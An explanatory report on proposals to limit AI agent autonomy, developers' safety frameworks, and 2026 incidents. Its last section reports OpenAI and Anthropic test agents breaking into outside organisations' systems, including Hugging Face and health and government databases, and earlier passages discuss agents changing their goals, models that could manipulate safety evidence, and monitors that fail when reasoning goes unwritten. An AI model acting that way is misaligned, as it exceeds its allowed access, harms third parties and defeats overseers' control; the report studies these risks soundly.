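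They want developers to add steps that deliberately slow supervisors down and to show more clearly what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them practised at the job itself. At the invoice firm, the manager might settle some of the week's disputes herself before looking at the agent's answers, since people tend to agree with a suggestion they have already seen. This would use up some of the time the firm bought the agent to save.

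If human control weakens with use, semi-autonomous systems are riskier than they look and closer in risk to fully autonomous ones, which are no safer as a result. A limit on autonomy that requires a person's approval but does nothing to keep that person competent may then protect people less each year.

### Lines at the machine's own goals

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden made a similar call in their July 2025 paper *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They draw the line differently, using a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the first level achieves the objectives people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it is at the third level without responsible human oversight.

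Their most serious concern is that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that harms humanity. They also worry that AI picks up deception and prejudice from the human material it learns from. They do not oppose autonomous AI in general, but they reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will always hold.

This line would allow most autonomous AI workers. The invoice agent can negotiate with suppliers unattended and still be at the second level, because the firm set its objective. The ban applies more clearly to the AI that Zuckerberg wants Meta to make room for, which would direct and advance its own goals, though Meta might reply that closely monitoring such systems counts as responsible oversight.

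Any agent with a broad enough assignment has to choose goals of its own along the way. An agent told to cut the cost of supplies might drop every small supplier, and it is hard to say whether that is a means or a new objective. Adewumi and colleagues also cite evidence that current models sometimes change the goal they were given. If so, a developer could cross this line without deciding to.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from several countries, drew a clearer red line in 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that under this line, no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. People would therefore have to take part in the work as well as permit it. This is close to a true autonomy ceiling, but it covers only one job, the one OpenAI plans to give its automated researcher.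 According to the same paper, the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager approves a month of research into cheaper training and the system chooses every experiment, she has approved the project but perhaps not the resulting improvement.

### Closing the gates

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls on governments to ban AI systems that match or exceed the best people in autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them), all at once. He accepts systems that lack at least one of these properties, which he calls Tool AI. They could be very capable, and he expects them to deliver much of what people want from AI in medicine, science and education.

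He chose the combination because it makes people so effective and would let companies replace them wholesale. Several of his arguments would hold even if researchers learned how to make AI reliably do what its owners want. For example, a few companies could absorb much of the economy, and rival powers might go to war to stop one country from gaining a decisive advantage. He also thinks requiring approvals wouldn't be enough, because people could never meaningfully control a system that is independent and far faster and cleverer than they are.

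Unlike the Hugging Face researchers, Aguirre explains how governments could enforce his limits:

- Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Law, together with security features built into the chips, would cap that computing power. He thinks this is feasible because only a few manufacturers make specialised AI chips.
- Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when nobody can prove fault. Makers of more limited systems would be protected from it.
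- The most capable systems would need strong guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

Governments would start with national rules and extend them by treaty. Humanity might later decide to build more powerful and independent systems, but only deliberately, collectively, and once science and institutions were ready.

The caps limit how capable a system can become and how fast it can run, which helps a supervisor keep up, but they don't limit autonomy directly. A company that stays under the cap could still let a general, capable model act without approvals. In early 2025 Aguirre could describe general systems as needing constant human oversight, but that no longer describes Anthropic's own agents, which run mostly under the supervision of software.

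The liability rule would have more effect here. If the maker of the invoice software uses a general model that matches a good accountant, the product counts as a tool and the maker is protected as long as a person approves payments. Without that approval, the product may fall into the strict class, where the maker pays whenever the agent sends money to the wrong account. The maker would have a financial reason to keep the approval step or to charge customers more for removing it. Courts would have to decide whether a general model that only handles invoices still counts as general, and whether approval by a manager who never rejects a payment counts as oversight.

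### An AI that explains and doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, wants to develop AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that nobody knows how to give an agent goals that rule out unwanted behaviour. If people word a goal loosely, a clever agent will find a loophole, as people do with laws. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in every test but departs from it later. Almost any goal also gives an agent reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The researchers can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but they think the possible harm is severe enough to require great caution.

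Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data it has seen, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. A doctor might ask whether a compound will shrink a certain tumour and get an estimate with an explanation that she can question further. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system would be honest because it would be trained to explain what people say and do, instead of imitating or pleasing them. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. Scientist AI is still a research plan, and no working system at scale yet supports these claims.

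They try to keep the predictor from developing hidden goals. The training objective doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. Users can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist, so that it can't, for example, shape an election by forecasting the result. If these measures work, the predictor will have no goals of its own.

But developers don't control what people connect to a predictor. Suppose a laboratory writes a short program that queries the predictor for which of a thousand experiments is most likely to reveal a useful drug, sends the answer to a robot, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. The predictor still only makes predictions, but the whole system pursues a goal for weeks with nobody involved, which puts it at level 5 on the user-role scale. Bengio and colleagues come close to making this point themselves when they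 write that predictions can be turned into experimental designs without an agent.

Such a loop should still be safer than an ordinary agent, because the part that does the reasoning has no reason to deceive whoever reads the log. But the loophole problem can return through the questions it is asked. If asked which message would most probably get a supplier to accept a lower price, an honest predictor might correctly choose a threat. So Scientist AI can probably remain non-agentic as a model, but nothing in the design keeps the systems around it non-agentic.

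The paper also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an ordinary agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if that probability exceeds what society will tolerate. People would set the tolerance, but the software would make each decision. Even with a tolerance of one in 10,000, an agent that took a million actions, each just under the limit, would be expected to cause about 100 harms. Anthropic's filter handled more than a billion decisions in August, so keeping expected harms below one a month would require a tolerance of less than one in a billion. It would be very hard to check whether any model can estimate risks that small.

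Bengio and colleagues would rather developers didn't build general agents, but they accept that society may choose to. They propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail to make unattended agents safe to deploy, which would make those agents easier to sell if it worked. They also propose using it to help people build superintelligence more safely. They have no enforcement plan and hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers.

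### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, is the shortest of the calls and has the most signatures. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 prominent signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

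The *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long, and it probably helped to bring such people together because it leaves so much open. A repost includes a paragraph of context that defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Autonomy isn't part of the definition, so the prohibition would cover a superintelligent adviser that never acts, but Musk could build Macrohard, his software company run by agents, if the agents were only as good as skilled people.

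The two conditions for lifting the ban would require companies to convince scientists and the public instead of deciding for themselves. The Statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether they have succeeded, so a few determined sceptics could deny that a consensus exists, and a company could claim one early by counting its own scientists.

In a comment on plex's 2025 forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, Greg Colbourn quotes polling in which 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and only 5 per cent supported the current fast, unregulated development. These figures are rough without the sample or question wording, but they suggest that the public is far from strong buy-in.

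### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Amodei. By early August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki and Sutskever.

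The letter bases its case on the prospect of automated AI research. Its signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating it, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, according to the text Mowshowitz reproduces in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They want the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

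The letter asks for preparations for a pace limit but doesn't ask any company to stop anything now, so a developer could sign it and still start a larger training run. The phrase "if it ever becomes necessary" also leaves open who would decide that a limit had become necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which is easier to do when it doesn't yet restrict them.

Even so, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years, partly because he thought it remarkable that such a letter got so much support. The signatories know the systems and would themselves lose something in a slowdown. They also have a reason to involve the government, since the companies face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows alone loses ground. Altman said on a podcast after the July break-ins that the industry might have to pace development to give society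 time to adapt. Amodei's September essay proposed how to do it.

### A pause, and then negotiations

The AI Futures Project wants much more than tools. On 1 December 2026, Lifland proposed an American pause followed by talks with China. The goal is to prevent anyone from developing AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. If the talks failed, the United States would cautiously resume its own work and look for ways to slow China down.

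The group isn't satisfied with milder measures because its modelling suggests they would gain too little time. It considered a rule that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Even on the generous assumptions that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, the group predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges from the group's own model, so their rough size matters more than the exact numbers. A delay of a few months falls far short of the many years of slower progress that Lifland considers necessary.

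He would therefore rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research than block individual models that reach dangerous thresholds. He also supports giving the government the power to block such models. He expects the government's decisions to be disputed, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but he prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities.

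This call would interrupt the developers' plans sooner than any of the others, because it would immediately halt work on OpenAI's automated researcher. It would have much less effect on AI workers that already exist. A pause on research wouldn't by itself stop a firm from letting a current model pay its invoices unattended, and with no better models coming, developers might put more effort into selling the ones they have.

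### The calls compared

| Call | Autonomy ceiling | Capability limit | Pace limit | Safeguard condition | Who decides, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues, 2024 | Yes, for AI that improves itself | No | No | No | People approve each case |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025 | Yes, for agents that write and run code without constraints | No | No | No | No enforcer named; permanent |
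| Adewumi and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, for AI that sets its own objectives without oversight | No | No | No | No enforcer named; permanent |
| Aguirre, 2025 | Only for systems that are also general and highly intelligent | Yes, through caps on computing power | No | Yes, for the most capable systems | Governments, until humanity chooses otherwise |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Partly, by preferring AI that doesn't act | No | No | Partly, through guardrails on agents | Researchers, developers and policymakers; no end date |
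| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes, consensus and public buy-in | Scientists and the public, until both agree |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | No | No | Tools for one, if needed | No | The US government helps build the tools; trigger left open |
| Lifland, 2026 | No | No | Yes, starting with a full pause | Yes, high confidence in safety | The US government, and China if talks succeed |

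Only the first three of the eight calls are for a ceiling on autonomy itself, and each covers a special case. None would clearly require a firm to keep having a person sign off on its payments, the kind of limit that would matter most to the clerk in the invoice example.

Enforcement may be one reason. Inspectors can count chips, and a government can find out about a very large training run. But an agent's autonomy often depends on a setting that customers can change in a minute in their own software, and no regulator could watch every office. A developer is much better placed to enforce a limit because it writes the software and decides whether that setting exists.

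## What do the developers' safety policies and product rules say about agents acting alone?

The leading companies have two kinds of rules for their own models and agents. Safety frameworks govern which models a company may train, use and sell. Documents about model behaviour and the settings in each product govern what an agent may do without asking.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published procedure for dealing with models that could cause severe harm. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which a model would need extra protection. It then tests its models and, if one reaches that level, adds protections such as stronger security against theft of the model or software that blocks certain answers. Anthropic published its framework in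 September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third frontier company to adopt one, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

The company runs most of the tests and makes the decision itself, often on incomplete evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" the most serious level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model. OpenAI was acting without proof of the danger, which is more cautious than waiting for it.

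These frameworks mostly set conditions for safeguards, and their thresholds have less to do with independence than they used to. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without help. In October 2024, Anthropic changed it to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, having decided that the ability, at the level first described, didn't justify the next tier of safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for autonomous replication either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lists it as a research category, meaning a risk it doesn't yet understand well enough to track. Both companies still have thresholds for models' ability to do AI research.

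### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The relevant threshold covers AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" what big groups of leading researchers do, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself are the examples, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. It will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

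- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, and automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling. The previous rate means both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.

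Doubling the rate of progress is a high bar. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power and triples the efficiency of its algorithms in a year, so its effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would get two years of growth in one, and its effective scale would grow 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

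In July, Anthropic also said it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed level because new ideas had become harder to find. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is reasonable, but it means agents could run nine-tenths of the company's experiments unattended without meeting the second test. They wouldn't meet the first test either until they could replace the entire research staff.

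By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have funded ambitious security projects to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. By then it also plans to be keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for threats from staff or from the systems themselves, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It aims to examine Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by looking at the network's internal workings, and to become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It plans to publish regular Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside expert reviewing them.

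These measures would make it easier to catch an agent doing something wrong, but none limits how much an agent may do without approval. The policy's most direct rules on unattended work concern disclosure. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if the company never releases it to the public. Anthropic therefore treats such research as permitted, provided that it publishes an assessment of the risks.

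Alongside its own plans, Anthropic recommends stricter standards for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and should show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then have done much of the research behind the safety argument, and might have manipulated the evidence. It says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

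### Crossing the line in November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says its models hadn't reached the threshold. It also argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic had failed to notice was very unlikely, though it considers catastrophic harm from such misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but that review is weak evidence because of the concern about manipulation that Anthropic itself raises.

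Anthropic asked METR to check its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and found that, by October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a year, that range gives annual growth of between about 17-fold and 729-fold. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

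METR also measured the speed-up against Anthropic's pace a year earlier, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest pace before AI helped much. The speed-up measured against the policy's baseline could be larger or smaller. Anthropic heavily redacted the public version of the report, so METR couldn't show most of the evidence it found most convincing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the line. She works at METR but wasn't part of the project and hadn't seen the full report.

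Early in November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November and says the model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that judgment uncertain. As Zinner says, both can be true, because the amendment concerns the company's rate of progress, and the policy allows Anthropic to count progress that it expects but hasn't yet seen.

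Some of the planned protections were ready. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for finding holes in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early, using an automated system whose results it compared with those of its public bounty programmes. It had also started its ambitious security projects by April. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading, but doesn't specify which part. McCandlish had promised that a fuller account of where Anthropic stood would follow within weeks. Crossing the threshold didn't oblige the company to stop anything.

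### What happened to the promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic couldn't build those safeguards in time, it would have had to wait, whatever its competitors were doing.

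Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do.

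Three promises that depend on competitors replaced the old one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
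| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic says it has met the threshold, but it could hardly have the clear evidence the top row requires that nobody else is close, because OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern and is working towards a full researcher. The second row requires strong evidence about the safety of competitors' unreleased models, which companies seldom share. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a row applies. Embedded evaluators could eventually supply some of it if companies let them share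 their findings with each other.

In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even outside the three situations. This has some value as a statement of intent, but every company is free to pause, and the old promise was meant to remove that discretion. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose exchange with Amodei appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the change from the old promise among his reasons for doubting the company, objecting that it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including a delay to one of its Mythos models.

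The best defence of the rewrite is that, if Anthropic didn't expect to keep the old promise while its rivals raced ahead, withdrawing it was more honest than letting outsiders rely on it. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before finding out whether a pause would have persuaded anyone to follow. The new version also makes it harder for other developers to promise restraint, because a rival that might have agreed to stop if Anthropic did now knows that Anthropic may stop only if the rival is far behind or already safe.

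The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, now decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's current published *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. The framework tracks three categories: AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. Each has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches Critical,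 OpenAI must also have enough safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

For self-improvement, Critical is roughly the point at which a model becomes a "superhuman research scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, says OpenAI doesn't explain how such a model would differ from existing systems that outperform people at narrow tasks. It also finds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the published tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI, which has the most to gain from automating research, was therefore the only one judging how close it had come.

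It's also unclear what OpenAI would do at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum analysis, noted in 2025 that the company hadn't yet specified its response. The threshold could be very strict or nearly meaningless, depending on what protections the company chooses when it gets there.

OpenAI can also relax its rules in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 update, OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its older rules ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. OpenAI's exception covers release and Anthropic's covers development, but both allow a careful company to loosen its rules because of what a careless rival does.

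Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's daily practice has become stricter than its published framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI aspires to a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, and is still drafting the framework.

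OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During training, OpenAI cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and keeps each model in a sandbox with few privileges. Teams of its strongest models try to escape so that OpenAI can find weaknesses before a model in training does. Software also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

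These restrictions are serious, but they apply to what an agent can reach. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they reduce its agency but not its autonomy. An automated researcher in a sealed cluster could choose and run its own experiments for a month without breaking any of these restrictions. The monitors would read its actions and report any that looked wrong to people.

This approach depends on monitorability, which OpenAI measures during training and before deployment. A model that intends to cheat is easy to catch only if it writes that intention down. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on written reasoning less and less, so the protection could weaken as the company gives its agents longer and more important work.

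### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets what it calls critical capability levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. The company updated the framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding a lower set of tracked capability levels in some areas so that it notices risks sooner.

If a model reaches a critical level, Google improves its safeguards and writes a safety case arguing that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises such policies, a corporate governance body must approve the case before Google makes the model generally available. Google also recommends particularly strong security at the levels for machine-learning research, because someone who stole the model could remove most of its protections.

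In-house use matters most for a research agent, since the company may never sell it. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach advanced capability levels for AI research, because these "can also pose risk". Of the three frameworks, this one most clearly requires a safety argument before the company uses such agents internally on a large scale.

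The argument still goes to Google's own managers. Frontier Risk approves of the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but says the new governance section is thin and the framework depends on internal judgment. According to ConductAtlas, Google admits that it is still only exploring automated monitoring for models that could reason their way around human control.

### A junior researcher under all three frameworks

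Suppose each of the three companies finishes a model that can do everything a junior AI researcher does. It takes a well-defined question, writes the code, runs experiments for several days and reports the result, and it costs less than a junior researcher's salary. Each company's research director wants to run 1,000 copies around the clock without anyone approving individual experiments.

Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, which this model would have crossed. The company would then have had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks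 later, the rewrite of the policy removed the threshold.

The model now falls short of the test for replacing the whole research staff, and it would meet the other test only if it helped double the company's rate of progress. Anthropic would probably have to assess it under a different category, for AI systems that the company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work. If 1,000 copies ran unattended, a Risk Report would also have to cover the model. The director could go ahead after that assessment, or before it, because the policy allows the company to report on some internal models up to 30 days after deciding that they pose a significantly greater risk.

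Anthropic had reasons for the change beyond convenience. It had already begun publishing sabotage reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and Risk Reports continue that practice. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the 1,000 copies than they would have under the old rule, although the old rule could have made the director wait.

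A model that works like a junior researcher is far from superhuman, so OpenAI wouldn't rate it Critical. It would rate the model High at most, and would need adequate safeguards before deploying it. Under the November practices, the model would also have to pass a safety review before employees could use it, and software would monitor all 1,000 copies. The director would get the agents later, and they would have had much less internet access during training, but the director wouldn't have to approve their experiments.

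Google's director might face the most paperwork. If the company judged that the model had reached an advanced level for AI research, it would need a safety case to deploy it at that scale. The copies could run all night once managers accepted the safety case. If the model had not reached that level, it might still fall under a tracked level, which would mean closer attention.

None of these frameworks forbids the director's plan, though each company sets conditions on security, monitoring and the quality of the argument about risk. A person must decide whether the programme may start, but does not have to approve each experiment within it.

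### Rules for the agent's own behaviour

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and updated it on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI organises the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Under the new version, a model should work out what people want and value instead of following an instruction literally, and it should remain subject to human oversight.

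Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the spec, the model should check with the user when it expects that they wouldn't endorse a request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity they might want. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. An invoice agent told to "clear the backlog" should therefore ask before rejecting every disputed invoice.

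But the model decides when to ask, as in Amodei's description of powerful AI. This protects the user only if the model recognises when it is unsure, and an agent that is confident but wrong about a bank account won't ask.

The Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody using a model can override root-level rules. Users can explicitly switch off user-level rules, and even a hint in the context can override a guideline. In the October update, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. A side effect is a change an agent makes that its task didn't call for, such as closing a supplier's account to make a balance come out right. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but he cites Claude Opus's view that it made no practical difference, since users could already do much the same.

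Even if so, the new ranking shows which protections OpenAI thinks a customer is entitled to give up. One argument for it is that a firm testing an agent on dummy accounts doesn't need a warning every time a balance changes. But the customer can also remove the warnings when the agent pays real suppliers, who have no say.

Anthropic's equivalent is a public constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec sets out principles and rules of action. An outside auditor can test whether an agent followed a rule to warn the user about a side effect, but would find it much harder to establish whether the agent showed good judgment in staying silent. But a model with good judgment might stop in situations that no rule covers, which are common in long unattended work. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan includes searching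 for training processes or data that are out of line with the constitution, to catch departures from the character it intended.

The statement in OpenAI's new Model Spec that an agent will check before doing something drastic describes a goal for future models. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and that it is still exploring ways to train them to absorb its principles.

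### Permission settings

A permission setting is more dependable than written guidance because ordinary software enforces it regardless of the model's output. Coding agents commonly have settings that range from asking before each edit or command to running without approval. A user can therefore move the same agent from level 2 to level 5 on the user-role scale within hours, without asking the developer.

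Users have an obvious reason to loosen the setting. If an agent needs to run 200 commands to fix a fault, and a programmer takes ten seconds to read and approve each one, she will spend more than half an hour on approvals, with too little time between them to do anything else. She could approve harmless kinds of commands in advance, such as reading files, and keep the prompts for deleting data or sending it elsewhere. That is a good compromise if she can tell in advance which commands are harmless. If she can't, she may approve everything, including commands that needed a second look.

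A sandbox makes it easier for a programmer to let an agent run and review the finished work once. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during training, but says alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access, including in the version of its coding agent that people run on their own computers. Those users may have given the agent access to passwords, customer records and a live website, and the setting they chose determines whether it asks before using or changing them.

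## What did the developers do when their agents exceeded their instructions in 2026?

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened inside the developers' own training and testing, where no customer had chosen to let an agent act alone by switching off its approval prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in response, and most of it restarted within weeks.

### What the agents reached

In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued the year before against building fully autonomous agents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents also got into four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, unauthorised contact between OpenAI's agents had been visible inside the company since May, but nobody understood its significance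 until a security alert in July.

An experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes unauthorised access aimed at Australian government and United Nations systems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It was less open about an earlier case, in which agents took over an old German-language wiki. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months without disclosing it.

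Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had already completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It paused because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown of Astra perhaps the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model over its hacking ability. But OpenAI had already said it would eventually release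 Astra, so only the length of the delay was undecided.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one and let them resume under tighter isolation. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

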